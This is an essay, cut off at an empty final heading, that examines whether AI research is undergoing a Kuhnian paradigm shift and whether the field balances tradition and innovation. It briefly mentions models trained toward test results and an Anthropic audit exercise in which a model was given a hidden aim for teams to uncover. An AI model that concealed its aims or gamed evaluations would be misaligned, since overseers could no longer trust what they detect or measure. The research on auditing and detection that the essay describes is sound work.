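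The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi adapted Kuhn's idea of a paradigm to technology in 1982. He defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving selected technical problems, based on selected scientific principles and materials. Engineers who adopt one follow a "trajectory", improving qualities such as speed and cost while paying little attention to alternatives. Funders, firms and markets help decide which paradigm wins. Engineers can switch paradigms without encountering an anomaly. Electronics firms replaced vacuum tubes with transistors because transistors were smaller, more reliable and eventually cheaper, not because anyone had found a flaw in the theory of vacuum tubes.

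Deep learning followed this pattern closely. Researchers kept adding data and computing power, which an Apple scientist described to Koch and Peterson as "the path of least resistance". DARPA chose the problems for the first benchmarks, and Google and Facebook later had the data and the money to take the lead. This view also fits the history of neural networks. *Technical Perspective*, an introduction to the AlexNet paper, calls the current enthusiasm for them the third wave. An old design can become the best one when someone invents the right chip. Older methods also survive where they suit the job. Many data scientists, for example, still use decision trees when they have little data or need to explain a result.

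Some writers apply the idea on a larger scale. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) describes AI as central to the current technological paradigm and compares it to earlier technologies that drove long cycles of economic growth. This claim about the whole economy could be true even if AI researchers had never changed their methods.

Dosi's account leaves out that many symbolic researchers, besides choosing a tool, believed that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols according to rules. Many linguists also thought that a machine would need the rules of grammar to use language. Deep learning has shown that a machine can use language fluently without anyone writing those rules for it. In that respect, researchers did replace a belief with an incompatible one, as Kuhn's definition of a revolution requires. A machine's success is only indirect evidence about how people use language.

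## Is AI research changing paradigm now?

Around 2020, many AI researchers settled on training one very large network on as much text as possible, expecting larger networks to perform better. By 2025, some of the people who had done most to make deep learning dominant were saying this approach would not be enough. Others said a better one already existed. Their proposals differ greatly in how much of the old approach they would keep.

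### What would count as a revolution

Kuhn's account of 1962 suggests four things to look for:

- a failure that researchers recognise and that keeps resisting their methods;
- a loss of confidence in those methods;
- a rival approach with exemplars of its own, so that others have solved problems to copy;
- new standards for what counts as success.

Kuhn later allowed for revolutions without a crisis, and deep learning itself took over without one, so the absence of a crisis is only weak evidence that nothing is changing. Whether a rival approach has exemplars matters more than whether there is a crisis, because researchers have little reason to switch to an approach that has solved nothing. The rival must also conflict with something they believed, in this case that a large network will acquire almost any ability if it has enough data and computing power. Adding a new stage of training is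 compatible with that belief, but the view that language models will never plan properly, however large they are, contradicts it.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way to reason at length. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for doing something similar.

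In DeepSeek's method, the model writes several answers to one question, a program scores them, and the training compares each score with the group's average. If one answer out of four is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The right answer is 0.75 above the average, so training makes the words in it more likely. Each wrong answer is 0.25 below, so its words become less likely. If all four answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

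The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent. If its chance is one in 10,000, that probability falls to 0.16 per cent. A network that had learned nothing from text would almost never write a correct proof by luck, so developers pre-train a model on text before they use reinforcement learning.

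The large AI companies all adopted this approach because text is finite and ever larger pre-training runs are slow and expensive, not because a result had contradicted what they believed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up the later stages of training.

In another analysis, Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around when reasoning models appeared. Three of its four measures showed this acceleration. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggested that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, progress sped up only where researchers had applied the method, which is how normal science usually advances. However,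 several other things changed in the same months, including models using more computing power for each answer, so the data cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

The standard of success has changed to some extent. In pre-training, a model does well if it predicts the next word, and in reinforcement learning it does well if its answer passes a check. But developers apply both standards to the same network, one after the other, so reinforcement learning is a large extension of the existing approach.

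### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the team behind the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wanted a bigger change. In a 2025 essay they announced an "era of experience", in which machines would learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

Silver and Sutton argued that good human data was running out and that a machine that imitates people can't get far beyond what people know. In an example that could have come from Kuhn, they wrote that a machine trained on human thought from a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, while one trained on thought from three hundred years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got from one way of thinking to the next by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton concluded that a machine would have to do the same. They imagined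 agents that act over months or years and take their rewards from measurable results, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam marks.

This programme has impressive exemplars. AlphaGo played better than any human, and a later Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. But in both cases a program could check whether the system had succeeded. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that AlphaGo had a well-defined environment and rewards, which most language-agent tasks lack. *Echo* (2026) calls the difficulty "the absence of an automatic oracle". If an agent rewrites a proposal, no program can check whether the new version does what its owner wanted.

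Researchers have tried several ways around this. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* trains agents on the situations their own actions produce, without any reward. *Echo* draws on the refinements users make. In *Forage V2* (2026), which cites Sutton's vision, agents write down what they have learned in documents that people and other models can read, so the experience outlasts any single agent.

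All these systems begin with a pre-trained language model. In practice, the era of experience has so far been an extension of how large networks are trained. Sutton said in a 2025 interview that language models were a dead end, because they learn to imitate what people say and have no goals in the world. An agent that learned open-ended tasks from experience alone, with no human text, would be an exemplar for a rival paradigm. AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero learned Go from experience alone in 2017, but nobody has built an agent that learns something like office work this way.

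### A return to research

Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divided the recent past into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He said companies had liked scaling because they knew a bigger model would be better, which made it a low-risk investment. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thought the field was going back to research, "just with big computers".

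Sutskever emphasized that models generalise much worse than people. They did extremely well on difficult tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one and then, when told about that, bring back the first. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. He suspected that companies made the problem worse by designing their reinforcement learning with the tests in mind.

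Sutskever accepted that evolution has prepared people to learn vision and movement quickly, while a network starts with nothing. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning.

This is a serious argument, but poor generalisation is not clearly an anomaly in Kuhn's sense. Scaling laws predict how well a model will predict text. They do not predict that it will learn from as few examples as a teenager does, so its failure to do so does not contradict them. Sutskever was proposing to judge models by a different standard, the number of examples they need to learn from, which learning curves already measured before deep learning.

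He also had no exemplar. He told Patel that he had opinions about the missing principle but could not discuss them, because companies no longer share all their ideas freely. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion to pursue its own research. He was not proposing to abandon neural networks either. When Patel mentioned that it is difficult to train models to judge their own progress partway through a task, Sutskever answered that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. The earlier age of research he described had produced the transformer, which changed how people built deep networks without replacing them. A second such age could be equally inventive and still be normal science.

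### World models

Yann LeCun has broken more sharply with language models. He left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and his new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he explained at a conference in July 2026 why he considers language models a dead end. He wants to build "world models", systems that learn how the world works by observing it and can predict the effects of their actions. He has said he cannot imagine a true agent without this ability.

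His preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let x be what the system sees now, a an action, and y what it sees afterwards. A network E, the encoder, turns each view into a list of numbers that describes it. Another network, P, tries to predict the later description from the earlier one and the action. Training reduces the error

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖².

The system predicts a description of the next scene rather than the scene itself, so it can ignore details nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. But if E gives everything the same description, the error is zero and the system has learned nothing. Designers therefore have to add a condition that keeps the descriptions varied.

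LeCun's supporters say the anomaly is language models' poor understanding of the physical world. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of world models, describes a 2024 study that trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to detour, which suggests that it had no proper map of the city. This is good evidence that a model can predict well without learning the structure behind its data, but it is weaker evidence about the largest models, which learn from far more than directions.

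The survey also quotes Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who says that "world model" has come to stand for everything that current systems lack. Researchers have not agreed on what a world model must represent. They also disagree about how to build one, with some following LeCun and others training systems to reconstruct scenes pixel by pixel. A loosely defined goal and competing methods are typical of Kuhn's pre-paradigm stage.

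Some researchers have lost confidence in language models. After studying them for more than seven years, Louis Castricato began to feel that he was hitting a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). But LeCun's approach has not yet had a success comparable to AlexNet, although the billion dollars invested in it shows that investors expect one. Tech Times reports that papers from his circle in May 2026 supported the goal of his design but found that current models are still brittle.

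Whether world models would count as replacing the present approach depends on the research community. LeCun would still train large neural networks on large amounts of data, so deep learning researchers in general could treat his success as another achievement of their field, but people who build language models would have to accept that predicting words was the wrong foundation. Kuhn allowed for revolutions that affect only one specialty, and this could be one of them.

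### The case for normal science

AI research is not in a crisis in Kuhn's sense, because its existing methods are not failing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* calls the opposition to scaling little more than a hunch, because there is hardly any evidence that scaling will stop working soon. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an independent group's analysis.

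The most direct evidence concerns pre-training, which Sutskever had expected to run short of data. Researchers judge it by log-perplexity, also called the loss. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words (or parts of words) that actually come next in a text, its log-perplexity is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n.

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one-quarter scores ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity is 4, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely words.

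In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, using a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by 2 per cent a year and now falls by 14 per cent.

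These figures come from one company and one kind of text, but they are the opposite of what people would expect if pre-training had stopped producing gains. They were also surprising, as Kuhn's anomalies are. But the scaling laws relate the loss to computing power and data, not to time. A sudden improvement could come from a much larger training run, better data or a better algorithm, and none of these would conflict with the belief that large networks keep improving.

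Better algorithms seem to have mattered a great deal. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that much of the recent growth in capabilities came from them, not only from more computing power, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimated how much computing power the company used.

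The share of progress due to algorithms is hard to measure exactly, because many algorithms help more at larger scales. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. But in a run of the 2025 size, they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 52 per cent of the tenfold total gain by the first calculation and 40 per cent by the second.

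McCandlish's statements are evidence that the field has done more than buy chips, but they do not show that it is changing paradigm. An algorithm that trains the same kind of network with a third of the computing power is normal science, like the work of Euler and Laplace on Newton's theory.

### Researchers who say the questions have changed

John Langford worked on machine learning for years at Microsoft Research, where he helped set up AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people. In September 2026 the company moved the group into its Microsoft AI division, and he left. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) writes that the division's leaders believed in scaling and "aggressively not research". The main job in the division was to obtain and refine data, but his colleagues wanted to invent new ways for models to learn.

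Langford admits that returns to scale are more predictable than returns to research, but he thinks pursuing only scale is a mistake. He cites experiments at ByteDance suggesting that a variant of a design from his group, the Full Bandwidth Transformer, could match a model twice its size. If this result holds, companies could halve the cost of training and running a model of a given ability.

He was a party to this dispute, and he describes only one company. Anthropic's account of its own progress suggests that research on algorithms is thriving elsewhere. His complaint is also about how to do normal science. The design he favours is still a transformer, and he judges it by its performance relative to cost, as supporters of scaling would.

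Kyle Roth, who works on natural language processing (the study of how computers can handle human language), describes a deeper change. In *AI research is dead, long live AI*, Roth (2026) writes that language models have hollowed out his field. AI research has absorbed some of its topics, such as speech recognition. Others, such as analysing the grammar of sentences, now count as leftovers from the symbolic era and belong to "computational linguistics". He estimates that at least half of AI papers present new prompts for getting a language model to do some human task. He adds that if ChatGPT was a Kuhnian revolution, the normal science that followed is incredibly boring.

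Roth's estimate is an impression, and he dislikes much of what AI companies do. But Kuhn said that after a revolution, some of a field's old problems can move to another science or be declared unscientific. Researchers had also expected this revolution. An essay in Nautilus recalls a 2015 workshop at which Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, compared the field to a rabbit in the headlights of deep learning, "waiting to be flattened".

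Roth's account therefore supports the view that language research had a revolution, which was largely over soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but it does not suggest that another is under way. His boredom fits Kuhn's description of normal science as mopping up, although Kuhn thought the people who do this work find it fascinating.

### Are interpretability and alignment pre-paradigmatic?

Interpretability and alignment, two fields that study AI systems, may never have had a paradigm. Interpretability researchers try to find out how trained networks work inside, and alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

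In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues used Kuhn's term "pre-paradigmatic" to describe interpretability, because researchers in the field did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge the results. Those from machine learning wanted a score to compare methods, while those who studied how people use computers wanted to test whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed to borrow the standards of natural science instead, by studying small parts of a network closely enough to make claims that others could refute. For example, in a network that recognises images, they found a neuron that responds to cars. It takes input from earlier neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, and it responds most strongly when the windows are at the top and the wheels at the bottom. Other researchers can test this account by changing the connections and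 checking whether the neuron behaves as predicted.

A shared exemplar for this field would be a network that someone has explained so convincingly that others learn the craft by repeating and extending the explanation. Neel Nanda and colleagues produced a good candidate in 2023. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 20 make 7. Nobody had told the network how to do this. They found that it treats numbers as angles, much as a clock does. For some whole number k, let ω = 2πk/113. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of ωa and ωb, and combines them by the rule

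cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).

For each possible answer c, it then computes cos(ω(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. It does this for several values of k at once, which makes the right answer stand out.

Others soon built on the result. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended the method to other mathematical operations, and Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks sometimes solve the same problem differently. Kuhn thought exemplars work this way, as when Huygens extended Galileo's treatment of the pendulum. But the original network is tiny and its task has a neat mathematical solution, whereas a language model may have no explanation of this kind.

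By 2025 some researchers thought the label was out of date. Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) argued that the field had taken over assumptions from neuroscience and from older work on neural networks, and had already gone through two small paradigms, the more recent of which was in crisis. Its main tool was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Ideally, each feature has one meaning that a person can recognise. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that these features were less useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests than a much simpler method was, and said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

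This episode resembles a crisis more closely than anything in the debate about scaling. The researchers had a definite expectation, a result went against it, and some of them lost confidence. Sharkey also suggested a rival method, which breaks down a network's connections instead of its activity, though he was working on it himself and had tried it only on small networks.

Sharkey and Olah can both be right, because on Kuhn's revised account even an immature field has paradigms in the wide sense. Interpretability researchers share many assumptions and techniques, but they have no assurance yet that their puzzles about the largest models have solutions.

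Alignment research seems further from maturity. In 2018 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, described the institute's work as "deconfusion", an attempt to find concepts that would let people think clearly about the problem at all. By the early 2020s, alignment researchers often called their field pre-paradigmatic.

They did have one widely copied success. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. About 900 such judgements were enough. Companies later used the same method to make language models helpful and polite. Some researchers see it as a first solution to the alignment problem. Others reply that it teaches a system to do what people approve of, which will not be enough once people can no longer judge its work.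 The schools that studied light before Newton were similarly divided.

A better exemplar might be a problem whose answer someone already knows. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, did not. Other researchers can repeat the exercise, vary its difficulty, and agree on which teams succeeded. However, people who can find a planted aim may not be able to find one that arose by accident.

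The companies' own statements in 2026 do not describe a mature science. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason not to let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits for measures such as pre-training loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Researchers can measure the loss to several decimal places but have no comparable measure of how well they understand a model.

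### Can anyone see a revolution from inside?

Scientists sometimes announce revolutions correctly. Lavoisier wrote in his notebook in 1773 that his work seemed destined to bring about a revolution in physics and chemistry, four years before he had a satisfactory account of oxygen. But the historian I. Bernard Cohen, who collected such declarations, found that Jean-Paul Marat had also considered his scientific work revolutionary, and Marat is now famous only for his part in the French Revolution. LeCun and Sutton may turn out to be like either man, and their confidence is not evidence either way.

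It is equally hard to know whether a successful approach will last. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, compares neural networks to steam power. Steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines in 1712, and for almost two centuries engineers kept finding new uses for them, in factories, trains, ocean-going ships and power stations. An engineer in 1890 could have pointed to an unbroken record of success. But petrol engines then beat steam engines in cars, and steam was never suitable for aircraft. Brooks concludes that nobody can tell in advance how far current methods will go. His warning is fair, but it always applies to every successful technology, so it cannot help anyone decide whether a paradigm change is happening now.

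AI researchers have an advantage over eighteenth-century chemists because benchmarks can quickly make a change of method visible, as ImageNet did after AlexNet won. But a benchmark gives a clear signal only if supporters of both the old and new methods accept it. A world model that controls a robot and a language model that writes software may have no test in common, so each side could keep succeeding by its own standards.

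Secrecy also makes a revolution harder to recognize. IT之家 notes that companies usually don't disclose how much computing power they use for training, and Sutskever would not describe his principle. A solved problem becomes an exemplar only when other people can study and copy it. If one company found a better way for machines to learn, outsiders might at first see only that its models had improved. They could easily mistake the start of a revolution for more normal science.

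## Does AI research balance tradition and innovation?

Even if no new paradigm is coming, a field's habits affect how easily one could arise. Kuhn thought a science needs both people who commit to a tradition and people ready to break with it. Several critics think AI research has the balance wrong, but some say the field prizes novelty too much, while others say it has too little variety.

### The demand for breakthroughs

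*Transformative research focus considered harmful* (Cooper and Licato, 2022) applies Kuhn's Utah essay to how funders and reviewers choose AI research. The US National Science Foundation asks reviewers how far each proposal explores "creative, original, or potentially transformative concepts". A DARPA office that funds AI research excluded projects that would mainly produce "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of the art". At AAAI 2021, a large AI conference, reviewers scored papers lowest on one criterion if their main ideas were incremental or not novel. Cooper and Licato think such rules reduce support for the work that reveals anomalies, and so make breakthroughs less likely.

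They take three types of normal research from Kuhn's essay and argue that each has trouble getting support:

- Explaining anomalies from earlier experiments. Reviewers often dismiss this as incremental because it extends a theory without overthrowing it.
- Applying a standard solution to a new problem, as Darwin did when he used geologists' methods in biology. Authors who cross disciplines have to show that they know two fields within the page limit for one.
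- Gathering data to extend a theory, as Tycho Brahe did. People who build cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the whole human mind, need decades to test them against the findings of psychology.

Builders of cognitive architectures often give each slight variation a catchy new name, perhaps to convince reviewers that it is fundamentally new. This makes it very hard to tell how the variations are related.

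Cooper and Licato also doubt that reviewers can recognise transformative work in advance. They point to a survey of 72 highly cited ecologists, only four of whom had realised at the proposal stage that their work would be transformative. They want funders to keep separate programmes for potentially transformative research, with specially trained reviewers, and to drop the criterion everywhere else. Normal research would get a much larger share of the funding opportunities. They also want public funders to release data on their decisions so that others can check whether the policy works.

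The argument about reviewers is convincing, but the evidence that normal research lacks support is weak. Cooper and Licato quote what funders ask for, which may differ from what they pay for. An applicant can describe a modest project as transformative, so the rules may have changed the language of proposals more than the research. One of their own examples also counts against their claim, because it shows reviewers leaving little room for an unfashionable approach rather than demanding too much novelty. Geoffrey Hinton recalled that a leading conference rejected one of his deep learning papers in 2009 because it had already accepted another on the subject.

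### Narrowing after the transformer

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) conclude almost the opposite in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They argue that researchers have crowded into the winning approach and are using up the variety that its successor will need.

They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. From each abstract they took the ten words with the highest TF-IDF score, which favours words that are frequent in that abstract and rare in others. They then counted how many papers each year had each keyword, and measured how unequal the counts were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If the counts in ascending order are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the coefficient is

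G = 2(x₁ + 2x₂ + … + nxₙ) / n(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) − (n + 1)/n.

This measure of keyword concentration is 0 if all keywords are equally common and close to 1 if a few of them account for nearly all the uses. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, when the transformer appeared, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years.

To illustrate the size of this change, suppose four keywords are used 40 times in total. Counts of 5, 7, 10 and 18 give a coefficient of 0.26, and counts of 4, 6, 10 and 20 give 0.325. The most common keyword's share rises from 45 to 50 per cent, which is a clear but modest change. Growth in the number of papers is unlikely to explain the actual change, since computer science also grew before 2017 without a change in the coefficient.

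Lu and colleagues also followed researchers between the subfields of AI, computer systems and theory. They labelled each author each year by the subfield in which that author had published most. Of 918,862 changes of label, 53.81 per cent ended in AI, which implies that arrivals exceeded departures by at least 70,000. With three subfields, up to half of all changes could end in AI even if as many people left it as joined it. A change of label also need not mean that anyone has given up a line of work, because a theorist who publishes mostly on machine learning for one year counts as having moved.

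Lu and colleagues traced the life of ideas by treating each noun as an idea. They counted an idea as born when it first appeared in at least ten papers in each of two successive years, and as dead after it failed that test for three years in a row. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and fell back each time. The number of living ideas rose towards a ceiling and then dropped below it, more steeply after the transformer than after AlexNet.

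### Is convergence just normal science?

A follower of Kuhn could object that a field is supposed to converge after a breakthrough. Lu and colleagues reply that they are concerned about what the paradigm leaves behind. Researchers can work hard on their current paradigm while the field keeps enough variety for someone to develop a successor. Neural networks, for example, survived for decades as a minority programme.

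The reply is fair, and Zollman's simulations also suggest that a few people need to keep testing an option that is temporarily unpopular. But the reply rests on a different view of where new paradigms come from. Lu and colleagues think people make them by recombining ideas that the current paradigm has not absorbed, whereas Kuhn thought people look for them because concentrated work has exposed a failure. If Kuhn was right, convergence may speed up the search for a new paradigm even as it reduces the number of ideas available. Nobody knows how much variety a field needs to produce a new paradigm, so a fall in variety alone does not show that the field is in danger.

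The evidence for repeated exhaustion is also weaker than the evidence for narrowing. Nouns are a poor measure of ideas. "Attention", for example, was a common word long before 2017, so the central idea of the transformer would not count as new. Lu and colleagues did get similar results when they used phrases. There have been only three cycles, and they accept that the latest, which began with large language models, is too recent to judge. The curve they fitted to each cycle has six adjustable numbers, but the cycle from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly values, so a good fit is weak evidence because the curve could fit almost any path.

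Lu and colleagues also warn that well-meant reforms can reduce variety. Several AI conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation with 100 researchers, five submitted about 20 papers a round and the others about two. When reviewing duties rose with submissions, the accepted papers clustered faster around a few established tastes. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration of how the policy could backfire, not a forecast.

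### A steady supply of topics

Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Espresso*, conclude that AI research is broadening. Their system uses a language model to label the topics of papers that users recommend on Hugging Face, a website where AI developers share their work. It covered 13,388 papers from May 2023 to April 2026. They measured the variety of topics each month by its entropy,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … ),

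where p₁, p₂ and so on are the topics' shares. If there are N equally common topics, the entropy is log₂ N. It stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics, and new topics kept appearing.

Both findings can be true. Du and colleagues began six years after the narrowing that Lu and colleagues measured, so they may have observed a field that was already narrower. They also looked at the 2 to 3 per cent of new preprints that AI enthusiasts liked, whereas Lu and colleagues looked at all of computer science. If a theorist switches from algorithms to language models, computer science becomes less varied, but the mixture of topics within AI may not change.

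The apparent variety also depends on how finely topics are divided. Five broad topics covered 56 per cent of the papers on Hugging Face: large language models, vision-language models, diffusion models (which generate images), multimodal models and reinforcement learning. The variety is mostly within these topics. Calling the entropy "stable" is generous, since it ranged from 6.9 to 8.6 bits, equivalent to about 120 to 390 equally common topics. The monthly number of papers more than tripled at its peak, and a larger sample usually contains more topics, so a flat entropy may hide some narrowing.

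### New methods, same framework

The Hugging Face data show how quickly researchers can change their methods without changing their framework. In mid-2024 about a quarter of the papers on reinforcement learning mentioned learning from human feedback. By early 2025 about 65 per cent mentioned GRPO, a technique that compares each answer's score with its group's average. A typical topic took eight months to reach its peak and then lost half its share within a month. Yet in nearly all this work, researchers assumed that the way to build AI is to train large neural networks.

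The two diagnoses are therefore compatible, because reviewers can demand a new method in every paper and still expect it to fit the accepted framework. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain how benchmarks encourage this. They call benchmarks and shared software "normal science with the friction removed", since anyone can quickly compare a new method with the old ones. Someone who proposes a different framework has a harder task, and must also compete with scores that others reached through years of tuning.

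Machine translation is one of their examples. Researchers had tried neural networks for it by 1997, but statistical methods led the benchmarks until the mid-2010s, when neural networks had enough data and computing power to compete. Another example is "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014), which introduced a method in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning, so the pressure of benchmarks can be resisted.

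The same pressure can hurt the patient research that Cooper and Licato defend. A paper that carefully explains why a successful model fails may offer neither a new method nor a higher score. Cooper and Licato observe that AI researchers usually expect a new model to outperform existing ones on established benchmarks, which Copernicus's system would not have done in 1543. The field may therefore have too little careful normal research and too few serious alternatives.

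The critics still disagree about money. Cooper and Licato would give normal research most of the funding opportunities, while Lu and colleagues want institutions to discourage concentration and reward exploration. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences accept some papers for their novelty and others for their performance, and choose partly by lot among submissions of similar quality. Reviewers would then not have to predict the next breakthrough, which all three groups think they do badly. But the neglected ideas that Lotfi and colleagues name all eventually succeeded, and they concede that nobody can observe the innovations that benchmarks may have prevented.

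### What AI agents propose

Scientists increasingly use AI systems to suggest research ideas, so the balance between tradition and innovation also depends on what these systems propose. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas in 12 fields using five agent designs and five language models. They gave each agent five related papers and told it to propose something novel.

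They converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treated the list as an arrow in space. The distance between two ideas is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The average distance between ideas in the same research area was 0.554 for the agents' ideas and 0.599 for human papers. These correspond to angles of about 63.5 and 66.4 degrees, so the gap is small, but it appeared in every field except mathematics.

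The agents also stayed closer to the papers they started from. Their average distance was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of those starting papers. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because people often cite a paper in passing while writing about something else.

Most of the novelty was in the methods. Only 10.5 per cent of the ideas had a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4 per cent included a new method. AI agents thus seem to vary the method and keep the question. Human researchers doing normal science also mostly keep their questions, so the low share of new questions is not in itself a sign of failure.

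Four of the five models were fairly small, and companies have since released much stronger ones. But the largest model in this study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced a narrower range of ideas than the small ones.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found less narrowing. They extracted the central puzzle from each of 121,640 recent preprints and asked 26 language models for hypotheses that might solve it. They then invited the preprints' authors to rate the results, and 6,749 took part. Models that reason before answering produced hypotheses as varied as the preprint authors' own, while models that do not tended to converge on similar ones.

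The difference may come from the task. Bao and colleagues gave the models a puzzle that a scientist had chosen, whereas Tang and Yang let the agents choose their own. The results suggest that the better models can think of varied answers but seldom think of new questions. In Kuhn's terms, they seem better suited to solving puzzles than to finding a new framework.

The models also rarely proposed that an expected effect is absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and for 90.6 per cent of those papers, no model proposed an absence. This matters for Kuhn's account because an anomaly is often an expected effect that fails to appear. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the human authors may have seen preliminary results that the models lacked.

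The scientists narrowed the choice further when they said which hypotheses they would pursue. They gave more than twice as much weight to the probability that a hypothesis was true as to its novelty, and they preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They may have been more cautious because they knew the hypotheses came from AI. Still, varied ideas from AI will not broaden a field if researchers pick only the familiar ones.

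### What scientists do with AI

A narrowing of this kind may already have happened in the natural sciences. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues identified 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million. They represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. They then took samples of papers with and without AI and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 per cent smaller for samples of papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests less of the exchange typical of a new field.

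Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. In Kitcher's model, ambition makes researchers spread out over different methods. With AI, ambition may instead draw them to the same areas, because AI works best where there is already plenty of data, and these areas offer quick results.

Hao and colleagues could not fully establish that AI caused the narrowing. They left out computer science and mathematics, and most of their evidence comes from the decades before language models.

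AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, seems to have broadened research instead. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after its release, basic research on proteins without a known structure grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. They have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development. AI may narrow research when it needs abundant data and broaden research when it supplies missing data, which would reconcile the AlphaFold result with the earlier one.

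### Teams of different machines

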